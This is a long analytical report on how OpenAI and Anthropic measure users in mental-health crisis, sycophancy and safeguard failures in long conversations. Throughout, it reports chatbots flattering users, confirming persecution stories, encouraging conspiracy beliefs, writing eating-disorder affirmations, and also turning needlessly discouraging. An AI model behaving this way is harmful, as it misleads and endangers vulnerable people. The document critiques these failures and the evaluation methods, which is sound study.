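Like any count of users in crisis, the estimates can't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress. OpenAI could get some evidence on this from its A/B tests. If signs of mania became more common among users given one version of the model than among those given another, the model would be a likely reason.

It is also hard to say whether ChatGPT's users are worse off than other people. Surveys of mental health usually ask people directly about their symptoms, often over a period such as a year. OpenAI counted what people typed in a week, and many people in crisis don't mention it to a chatbot. A weekly figure also can't easily be turned into a yearly one. If 0.15% of users showed suicidal intent each week, the yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they were the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they were different people every week.

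The estimates also don't show whether the problem is growing, since OpenAI has given only one figure for each sign. The company warned that its figures could change materially as its methods improved, and that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. If it reported 0.10% next year, the increase could come from a better classifier rather than a real rise. To find out which, OpenAI would have to run the new classifier on the old conversations as well, if it still has them.

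OpenAI's later posts on the subject don't update the estimates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, put the company's weekly users at more than 900 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the October rates still applied, but if they did, that would mean about 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million in each of the other groups.

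In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) called high-risk cases "uncommon" without giving a number. According to the post, some risks become visible only across several conversations, such as when a person hints at self-harm in one chat and asks a related but innocent-sounding question in another. A count that classifies each conversation separately would miss some of these people. To help ChatGPT respond to them, OpenAI now has a model write short notes about earlier warning signs, which could in principle make a future count more complete.

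OpenAI released its first report on teenagers in October 2026. The figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) measure time spent rather than distress. Teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used ChatGPT for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager took one or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI had left out this kind of figure a year earlier, but it doesn't show how well the reminders work, because many of these chats would have ended within five minutes anyway. A better test would show the reminder to a random half of the teenagers who were due to get one and compare the two groups.

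### Anthropic's count of emotional conversations

Anthropic's June 2025 study measured a broader category, affective use of Claude, whether or not users showed signs of crisis or dependence. *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) includes the classifier's instructions and describes the method in far more detail than OpenAI did for its October estimates.

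The researchers took a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from 6 to 18 April 2025, all from Claude's free and Pro accounts. They used Clio, a tool in which Claude itself sorts and summarises conversations. Claude first removed conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, such as cover letters and short stories. It then looked for six kinds of affective conversation:

- counselling or psychotherapy
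- coaching, in the sense of personal growth
- advice about relationships
- companionship
- romantic roleplay
- sexual roleplay

This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the sample. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%. Anthropic says such roleplay is rare because Claude is trained to discourage it. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much people want it or how common it is on other services.

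The count depends heavily on how the categories are defined. Help with a personal letter to a friend could count as affective, but help with a comforting message to someone else could not. To check for gaps, Anthropic separately asked Claude whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user. Of those it judged significant, 86% fell into at least one of the six categories. The rest often involved medical questions, dreams or poems, which Anthropic had excluded as requests for information. The 2.9% may therefore miss some emotional conversations, such as one in which a woman asks what a lump in her breast might be.

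Anthropic also had people check Claude's classifications, using conversations that users had agreed to share, for example by submitting feedback. Three people practised on 11 conversations and then labelled 100 on their own. They agreed with Claude on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time, which is respectable given that the labellers themselves found the categories hard to separate. But Anthropic did not divide the disagreements into false alarms and misses, so readers can't tell whether 2.9% is too high or too low.

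The study also found that Claude pushed back in less than 10% of the supportive conversations, typically for safety reasons, such as when someone asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. This could mean that people rarely said anything Claude should have challenged, or that Claude was too agreeable. The human labellers agreed with Claude's labels for whether it had pushed back 89.8% of the time. However, if pushback was as rare in the test conversations as in the main sample, a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with them about as often.

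Users' language became slightly more positive between their first three messages and their last three. Anthropic found this reassuring, but it is weak evidence that users felt better. As Anthropic pointed out, people tend to describe a problem first and discuss it more calmly afterwards. Anthropic also instructed Claude to score only the emotion a person expressed, regardless of the subject. Its example was "I feel such peace thinking about death", which Claude was supposed to rate as positive. A suicidal user who becomes calm after deciding to die would therefore count as having improved.

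### Anthropic's count of distorted beliefs and decisions

The June study left out delusions. The following January, Anthropic's researchers reported on a more closely related problem, which they call situational disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 1.5 million Claude conversations from mid-December 2025. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

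A transcript rarely shows whether any of this has happened to someone, so the researchers mostly counted conversations where it could. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, they looked for ones where Claude might encourage a false belief, make a moral judgment for the user, or take over a personal decision. The most common severe cases were of the first kind, which the paper calls reality distortion potential, but they occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers also counted conditions that might make harm more likely. The most common was vulnerability, with signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations.

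The researchers' descriptions are more informative than the rates. In some conversations, Claude responded to elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote a user's romantic messages for 50 to 100 exchanges or more, specifying even the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". A few conversations contained evidence that people had adopted conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement and then acted on them.

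Reality distortion potential only partly overlaps with OpenAI's category of psychosis and mania. A healthy person can come away from a chatbot with a false belief, and someone with psychosis can talk to a chatbot that handles the conversation well. OpenAI's October estimates count signs in the user, whereas reality distortion potential depends on whether the conversation, including what Claude does, could lead the user to a false belief. Counting signs in users is more useful for estimating how many people need help, while measuring reality distortion potential is more useful for finding faults in the model.

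Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend over time, which OpenAI has not done publicly. They used a separate set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, especially after May 2025. The increase coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the researchers did not conclude that the models caused it. The people who send feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters.

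In the same feedback, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Training on such ratings could encourage these conversations, just as it can encourage sycophancy. However, the ratings come from people who chose to give them, perhaps often right after the conversation, and those who later regretted an AI-written message may never have changed their ratings.

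### Users, conversations and messages

The table shows why these figures can't be used to conclude that one company's users are more troubled than another's.

| Source | What it counted | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Heightened emotional attachment | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Heightened emotional attachment | Messages | 0.03% |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Any affective use | Conversations | 2.9% |
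| Anthropic, June 2025 | Companionship or roleplay | Conversations | Under 0.5% |
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2026 | Severe vulnerability | Conversations | About 0.3% |
| Sharma and colleagues, January 2026 | Severe reality distortion potential | Conversations | Under 0.1% |

The first two rows describe the same sign on the same product, but the share of users is five times the share of messages. A single message may be enough to count someone among the 0.15% of users, while all that person's questions about recipes and tax returns lower the share of messages. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both figures, because a company that wanted to make the problem look small could truthfully publish only the share of messages.

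It is even harder to infer the number of people from a share of conversations. Suppose that 1,000 people each have 20 conversations with a chatbot, and that 2.9% of the 20,000 conversations, or 580, are affective. They could come from 29 people whose conversations are all affective, or from 580 people who each had one. The first case would be much more worrying as a sign of dependence, while the second would mean that more than half of all users had turned to the chatbot for support.

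Anthropic reported that no affective category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, so a few very active people did not produce the result. But the figure comes from a random sample of conversations, and someone who talked to Claude every night for two weeks might appear in it only once. Anthropic cautioned that such users could still exist. Its researchers did not follow individual users in either study, and in January they gave privacy as the reason for analysing only single transcripts. This seriously limits what the studies can show about dependence, which develops over many conversations. If a man opens a new chat every evening instead of ringing his sister, each chat may look like ordinary advice about his day.

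OpenAI's September 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT classified 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection, and another 0.4% as games and role-play. At 18 billion messages a week, the first category alone would be about 340 million messages, more than 60 times as many as OpenAI later flagged for emotional attachment. The gap shows how much the count depends on the definition, since most people who ask how to apologise to a friend are not attached to ChatGPT. The study also left out users under 18, according to Slashdot, so it has no data on the age group that many people worry about most.

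The same study also sorted messages by what the user wanted, and put 11% of them under "Expressing". This larger figure does not measure emotional use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which continues the series up to September 2026, defines Expressing as giving views or feelings without seeking information or action. "Ha, good one" would probably qualify, while the more emotional "How do I stop feeling so lonely?" would not, because it asks for information.

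Surveys give the highest figures. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites one in which 24% of American adults reported using chatbots for mental health, and another in which 16% had used AI for social companionship. In Britain, an estimated 8% of adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. These surveys count people, so someone who asked a chatbot about her anxiety once can be counted even if her next 500 conversations are about other things. They also cover every chatbot a person uses, including companion apps, whereas each company's logs cover only its own chatbots.

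## Explaining failures after release: sycophancy and long conversations

Outsiders depend largely on a company's own account to learn how its chatbot has failed users. OpenAI has published accounts of two failures. In spring 2025 it explained why an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and that August it admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

### The update of April 2025

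OpenAI's engineers usually test many small adjustments to a model's training separately, then combine them into one updated model and evaluate the result. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

According to OpenAI, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while.

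OpenAI then had to weigh the testers' impressions against good scores and satisfied users. It released the update because users had reacted well, and a week later called this decision "the wrong call". Press reports have since described internal warnings in more detail.

Sycophancy was already a known problem. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it, and Anthropic had been testing Claude for it since 2022, before releasing any model to the public. OpenAI could therefore have had a test for it by 2025.

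The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained about the flattery, and some found more serious problems. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

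By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, so some users had the sycophantic model for up to five days.

### Why approval rewards agreement

If a user asks whether he was right to shout at his brother, the answer "yes, you were provoked" is pleasant to read, and he will probably rate it before any damage to the relationship appears. Training on a high rating then reinforces the answer, whether he liked it because it was correct or because it flattered him.

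There is experimental evidence that people reward flattery. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on AI sycophancy, describes a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026. In an experiment with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again.

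Ratings were only one of several signals. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say what that signal was.

An invented example shows how several changes that each look harmless can have this effect. Suppose a model can give an honest answer, which scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, or a flattering one, which scores 0.6 and 0.9. Engineers are considering three changes, each of which moves a tenth of the total weight from the primary signal to approval.

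| Changes combined | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| One | 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Two | 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Three | 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Engineers who test each change alone will see the honest answer score higher every time. With all three changes together, the flattering answer scores 0.01 higher. Training repeatedly rewards the higher-scoring answer, so even this tiny lead can change the model's behaviour a great deal.

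Some of the real changes did not involve the reward. For instance, OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The example only shows why testing each part separately can't replace testing the combination for the specific fault.

OpenAI tested the combination, but the A/B test, like the new reward signal, relied largely on what users liked. If people prefer flattery, a model trained to please them will do well in that test. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on users' approval or on tests designed for other problems, and OpenAI overruled them.

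### What OpenAI added in its second account

OpenAI published its first account of the problem on 29 April, while the story was still in the news. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, called the post "relatively thin" and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published anything at all.

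Some of the remedies in that first post did not fit the cause well. OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but people can stay satisfied with flattery for months. It also planned to let users choose from several default personalities. That may help someone who finds the praise irritating, but a person losing touch with reality may well choose the personality that agrees with him.

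The second account, on 2 May, was much better. It described the extra reward signal, the missing test and the testers' doubts, which the first had left out. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. Willison called the new precautions sensible.

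OpenAI also changed how it described the danger. In the first post, it warned that sycophantic conversations could be uncomfortable, unsettling and distressing. In the second, it connected them with mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

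The company admitted that it had also communicated badly. It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and it explained too little about them in the release notes. Users who noticed that ChatGPT had suddenly started praising all their ideas would have had little reason to think the software had changed.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

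OpenAI made the second admission on 26 August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

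Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, however long the conversation has lasted. A conversation with 10 replies then has about a 1% chance of containing a dangerous one, and a conversation with 200 has about an 18% chance. OpenAI's admission is more serious because it means the risk of each reply can also rise as the conversation goes on.

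OpenAI did not explain why the training degrades. Anthropic's research suggests two possible reasons. A model tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, so one bad answer makes the next more likely and the conversation harder to correct. A long conversation also gives the user more chances to push back, and Claude is more likely to be sycophantic when users do. Both explanations are plausible for ChatGPT too, but neither company has shown that they caused the failures OpenAI described.

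OpenAI wrote that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards could fail in long conversations. It gave no date, so readers can't tell how long the company knew before telling the public. It also didn't say how many messages make a conversation long, how often the safeguards failed, or which models were worst. The post would be little help to someone deciding whether to start a new chat after an hour.

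By then, the public knew that some long conversations had gone badly. The New York Times had published an article about people whom ChatGPT's answers had sent "spiraling", which prompted Georgetown Law to write its brief on sycophancy. OpenAI had intended to wait until after its next major update to say more about users in distress, but published early because of "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The company confirmed that the length of a conversation could itself weaken the safeguards, which outsiders could have suspected from individual transcripts but could not easily have established.

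The August post described two other weaknesses. The software that blocks dangerous content sometimes underestimated how severe a message was. ChatGPT could also miss signs of illness unrelated to self-harm. OpenAI gave the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and ask curious questions, which could reinforce the dangerous belief even without praise.

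OpenAI said that it was strengthening the safeguards for long conversations and studying how to keep them working from one conversation to the next. Its later tests are at least better suited to finding the problem. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which the simulated user reacts to the model's answers. OpenAI checks every reply in these conversations for violations. Its standard tests check only the last reply, so a model could give dangerous advice halfway through, recover, and still pass.

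GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. That shows progress in difficult conversations, but an overall score can improve even if replies still get worse as a conversation goes on. Reporting the failure rate after 10, 50 and 200 messages would show more directly whether this happens.

### How companies now measure sycophancy

Three months after it withdrew the update, OpenAI published sycophancy scores in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It had given each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and could elicit a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. Lower scores are better, but OpenAI did not explain the scale, so 0.145 could mean that 14.5% of responses were sycophantic or that the average response was slightly sycophantic.

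The company also measured sycophancy in a random sample of real responses from early A/B tests of the fast version. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The offline score had fallen by 64%, so the two measurements roughly agree. Their agreement matters because in April the offline evaluations had looked good while the released product was sycophantic.

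OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the percentage reduction doesn't show how much sycophancy is left. A fall of 69% could mean a drop from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but if the same software produced both the reward and the test scores, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that the software detects.

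Anthropic relies more on simulated conversations. One model plays out a worrying scenario with Claude over dozens of exchanges, another scores the transcript, and people check some of the scores. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1, both for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions. They also did better than the other leading models Anthropic tested with Petri, its own version of the same tool. Petri is public, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

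The same three models did much worse when Anthropic gave them the beginning of an older conversation in which Claude may already have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic had not limited the sample to conversations with inappropriate responses, so in some cases there may have been little to correct. Even so, a newer model can't be relied on to correct course late in a flattering conversation.

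Anthropic attributed the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced the pushback in Opus 4.5. Later releases fit this explanation. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often a "wet blanket", meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

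Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reported a similar pattern in September. It describes about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model compared. The new model was less sycophantic overall, but less warm and more needlessly discouraging than Mythos 5. A company could probably eliminate flattery by making a chatbot disagree with everyone, so a sycophancy score is much more informative alongside a score for unnecessary discouragement.

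For this audit, Anthropic defined sycophancy as unprompted "excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", and counted encouraging delusions as an extreme form. The judge scored every transcript for every trait, including transcripts where the trait was unlikely to appear. The average sycophancy score therefore depends on how many scenarios gave the model a chance to flatter someone. Anthropic said the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

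It also acknowledged that most of the conversations are in English and that the audit covers very long interactions less well. OpenAI had found its safeguards weakening in long interactions. Anthropic replaced the model in November with the two announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September scores are for an older model.

### Sycophancy in personal advice

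Simulated conversations can't show how often real users get flattering advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept those from unique users, about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these (6%), people asked what they should do in their own lives.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on its willingness to push back, its frankness, and whether its praise was in proportion to the merit of an idea. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones, so Anthropic concentrated on them.

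In some of these conversations, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, though it had heard only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. For example, a man who hopes that a colleague's "see you tomorrow!" shows romantic interest may be told that it does, and act on it.

Anthropic attributed the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations to users pushing back more, since Claude is more sycophantic when they do. Sycophancy occurred in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations and 15% of others. If pushback raises the rate of sycophancy by 9 percentage points, that extra pushback would add only about half a point. Unless pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, most of the difference must have another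 cause. A likely cause is that users give one-sided accounts, which the absent partner can't correct.

To improve later models, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways people push back. Claude produced two responses to each, and another instance of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles. The researchers then tested new models on real conversations, shared by users as feedback, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved on other subjects.

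The test may exaggerate the improvement. If some of the bad responses came from Opus 4.6, choosing them made that model look worse than it usually is. Anthropic also cautioned that many things had changed between the two models, so it could not say how much of the improvement came from the new training. Anthropic had people check only a small subset of the grades.

Other researchers have reported far higher figures. In the Stanford study that Lee describes, 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people, who did so 39% of the time. Some of the users were right, so not all of these endorsements were sycophantic. A better test used about 2,000 Reddit stories in which most commenters thought the writer was at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Anthropic's 9% comes from ordinary requests for guidance, many of which involved no bad behaviour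 for Claude to excuse, so it is not evidence that Claude would do better on the Reddit stories.

### The accounts as incident reports

Judged as incident reports, OpenAI's accounts of its two failures are very uneven.

| | GPT-4o update | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A likely cause, which OpenAI called an "early assessment" | Safety training may degrade, with no reason given |
| Why tests missed it | Explained in detail | Not explained |
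| Scale | Dates and total weekly users, but no rate of sycophantic answers | No figures |
| Harm to users | Types of risk, but no cases or counts | A reference to recent cases, without details |
| Remedy | Old version restored within days | Work in progress, with no completion date |
| Follow-up | Sycophancy scores for GPT-5 | Simulated long conversations in later tests |

The best part of OpenAI's account is its explanation of why its tests missed the sycophancy. The company named the test it lacked and admitted overruling people whose doubts proved justified. Other developers don't need OpenAI's data to check whether they would have made the same mistake.

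The cause is less certain. OpenAI wrote that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. OpenAI could test this by retraining the April model several times, leaving out one change each time, and measuring each version's sycophancy. Neither account included such an experiment.

OpenAI has less excuse for not disclosing the scale of the problem, because it now has a way to measure it. The GPT-5 comparison used the most recent GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI withdrew in April. Running the withdrawn version through the same test would show how much worse it was. The comparison also suggests that restoring an older model did not solve the problem, since the GPT-4o that people were using months later still scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as the fast version of GPT-5.

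The accounts contain almost no information about harm. OpenAI recognised that the update could affect people's mental health, but did not report looking for anyone it had affected. It could have checked whether signs of mania or suicidal intent appeared in a larger share of conversations during those five days than in the weeks before and after. This comparison would miss small effects and anyone who became ill later, but even a clear null result would have been worth publishing.

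Outsiders can read the release notes for an update to check whether OpenAI listed the update's known limitations, as it promised. Its promise to block a release over expert testers' doubts is much harder to check, because the public would probably never hear of a model that OpenAI blocked.

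## Testing models before release and publishing the scores

OpenAI had long tested its models for self-harm, but until autumn 2025 its standard tests did not cover emotional reliance, psychosis or mania. It built two new tests for the GPT-5 update of 3 October 2025, and on 27 October it announced that all future models would go through them. OpenAI publishes the scores in system cards, the safety reports it issues when it releases or updates a model.

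OpenAI published the first scores the same day, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The main score, called "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that don't break OpenAI's policies. The model is given a prepared conversation and writes the next reply, then another language model checks whether that reply contains anything the policies forbid. If 926 out of 1,000 replies pass, the score is 0.926.

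A reply can pass a test without being helpful, so a model's score could improve as the model becomes less useful. For example, a woman might write that she hasn't slept for three days and that her neighbours are sending her messages through the radiator. The reply "I can't help with that, please see a doctor" would probably pass, but she may well close the app and tell nobody else.

### The October 2025 results

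In its blog post, OpenAI gave three kinds of evidence for each area. It tested the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, estimated the change in real conversations, and had clinicians compare the new model's answers with those of the older GPT-4o.

| Area | August GPT-5 passes | October GPT-5 passes | Fall in test failures | Estimated fall in real conversations | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings |
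|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

On the mental health test, the pass rate rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The 65-percentage-point rise in the pass rate is easy to confuse with the 65% reduction that OpenAI estimated for real conversations.

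OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the 27% does not mean that ChatGPT had been mishandling nearly three-quarters of its users with delusions. OpenAI explained in the system card for GPT-5.1, the next version, that the test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models. The new model has to correct a conversation that has already gone wrong. This happens with real users, for example when someone has kept one chat going since GPT-4o, but most conversations don't start that way.

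Choosing conversations this way also favours the newer model. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10% of difficult conversations, but on different ones. If engineers build a test from the first model's failures, the first model will score very badly and the second very well. OpenAI built its new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so some of the jump from 27% to 92% may come from this effect. The effect probably doesn't explain the whole jump, because the estimates from real conversations and the clinicians' ratings also improved.

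On self-harm, the test showed a slightly smaller improvement than OpenAI estimated for real conversations. OpenAI also added safeguards around the model during the period that estimate covers, which may explain the difference.

As with sycophancy, OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate of bad answers in real conversations, so the reductions don't show how many remain. About 1.8 million messages a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the August model had answered 10% of them badly, a 65% reduction would leave 63,000 bad answers a week. If it had answered 1% badly, 6,300 would remain. Both figures assume that the reduction applies to all such messages, but OpenAI estimated it only for "challenging" conversations.

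The self-harm figures also differ between the system card and the blog post. The card has separate scores for conversations about intent, which rose from 0.874 to 0.933, and for requests for instructions, which rose from 0.805 to 0.890. Failures therefore fell by 47% and 44%, compared with 61% in the blog post. The blog post's 77% for the August model is lower than both of the card's scores, so it can't be an average of them. OpenAI must have used different conversations or a stricter standard, but it didn't say which. Someone describing OpenAI's progress on self-harm could truthfully cite 44%, 47%, 61% or 65%.

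### What the clinicians added

The psychiatrists and psychologists are the best check on the automated judge, because they could object to an answer that OpenAI's policies allow. They rated 677 answers about mental health, 630 about self-harm and 507 about emotional reliance, and found fewer undesired answers from the new model in all three areas.

The clinicians' percentages look much less impressive than the test results, but they compare the new model with GPT-4o, while the test results compare it with the August GPT-5. GPT-4o may have been better or worse than the August GPT-5 on these conversations. OpenAI also didn't publish the share of GPT-4o's answers that the clinicians disliked, or say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each answer. If they knew, they may have rated the new model more generously.

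Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of answers. If every answer has a correct verdict and each clinician reaches it independently with the same probability, then 74% agreement means each is right about 85% of the time. An automated judge that passes 92% of answers is therefore applying OpenAI's rules to many cases on which professionals would disagree.

Psychologists can have good reasons to disagree. If a man says he has been thinking about death since his wife's funeral, one psychologist might want the chatbot to ask directly about suicide, while another might worry that mentioning a helpline at once will make him feel dismissed. A company has to choose one response when it trains and tests a model. By publishing the agreement rate, OpenAI at least shows that its choice is open to dispute.

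### From prepared conversations to simulated users

In a prepared conversation, the user's messages are fixed in advance, so they don't change with the model being tested. A user who becomes angry after a clumsy answer will still be angry when the test is run on a model that would never have given that answer. OpenAI tried to make such tests harder by using longer conversations. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations that it had selected as likely to cause failures.

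By August 2026 the company was also using simulated users whose responses depend on what the model says. For example, a simulated user can withdraw after a dismissive answer or mention a plan after a patient one. The score is the share of all the model's replies that don't violate policy.

This score can hide how the failures are distributed. In 100 conversations with 20 replies each, a score of 0.95 means 100 bad replies. There could be one in every conversation, which would suggest that the model fails occasionally with almost everyone, or they could fill five conversations, which would suggest that it fails consistently with a few kinds of user. These problems would need very different fixes, and publishing the share of conversations with at least one violation would help to tell them apart.

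Simulation also makes models harder to compare, because each model's replies affect what the simulated user says next. A model that encourages the user to open up will receive more messages about suicide and have more chances to say something wrong, so it may score worse than a model that discourages the user in its first reply. Simulated users can also be unrealistic, for instance by explaining their feelings more clearly than someone in a crisis would.

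Anthropic's models did well with simulated users but usually failed to correct course in the older conversations they took over. OpenAI's scores could depend just as much on how a conversation begins, so a good result with simulated users does not justify dropping the prepared conversations.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported gains in recognising danger that becomes clear only gradually. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the rate of safe responses "improved by 50%". OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, but if the rate rose by half and can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 67% or less. The model had been failing in at least a third of these test cases. By the same reasoning, the 39% gain in cases spread over several conversations means that the model had been failing in at least 28% of them.

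Those gains came partly from the notes that ChatGPT now keeps about earlier warning signs. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that nearly all the notes were mostly right, or that 78% scored 5 and 22% scored 2. The difference matters because a seriously inaccurate note could, for example, describe a nurse as possibly suicidal because she had asked about overdoses.

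### The self-harm score that fell in August 2026

OpenAI has also published scores that got worse. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on OpenAI's prepared mental health conversations, though still better than the August version. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1, a new voice model, had scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88 for the Advanced Voice Mode model. It called this a "slight regression". The failure rate had risen by half, from 12% to 18%. The test was built around cases that the old voice models handled badly, which should have favored the new model. GPT-Live-1 scored higher than the Advanced Voice Mode model on self-harm, at 0.96 compared with 0.89.

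OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an update to ChatGPT on 6 August 2026 that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant and gave paying subscribers a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests with simulated users, Sol scored about as well as its predecessor on mental health and emotional reliance, but its self-harm score fell by a statistically significant amount. The drop was larger than chance would easily produce, though not necessarily large.

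OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that online experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses in any of the three areas. It promised to keep monitoring the model and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

The offline result and the live one could both be right. The simulated users tried to draw out bad answers, which most real people don't do. OpenAI also ran the offline tests without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. Sol could have become worse at resisting a determined user without affecting many people in the live experiment.

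The live experiment could also have been too small to detect that a new model was worse. Suppose OpenAI gives each model to a million people for a week, each person sends 22.5 messages, and 0.05% of all the messages show suicidal thoughts. Each group would send about 11,000 such messages. If the old model answers 1% of them badly, it will give about 112 bad answers, and a new model that is a fifth worse will give about 135. Chance often produces a gap that big, so an experiment of this size would fail to detect the difference about 70% of the time. OpenAI did not publish the size of its experiment or the rates it measured, so readers can't tell how reassuring the result was.

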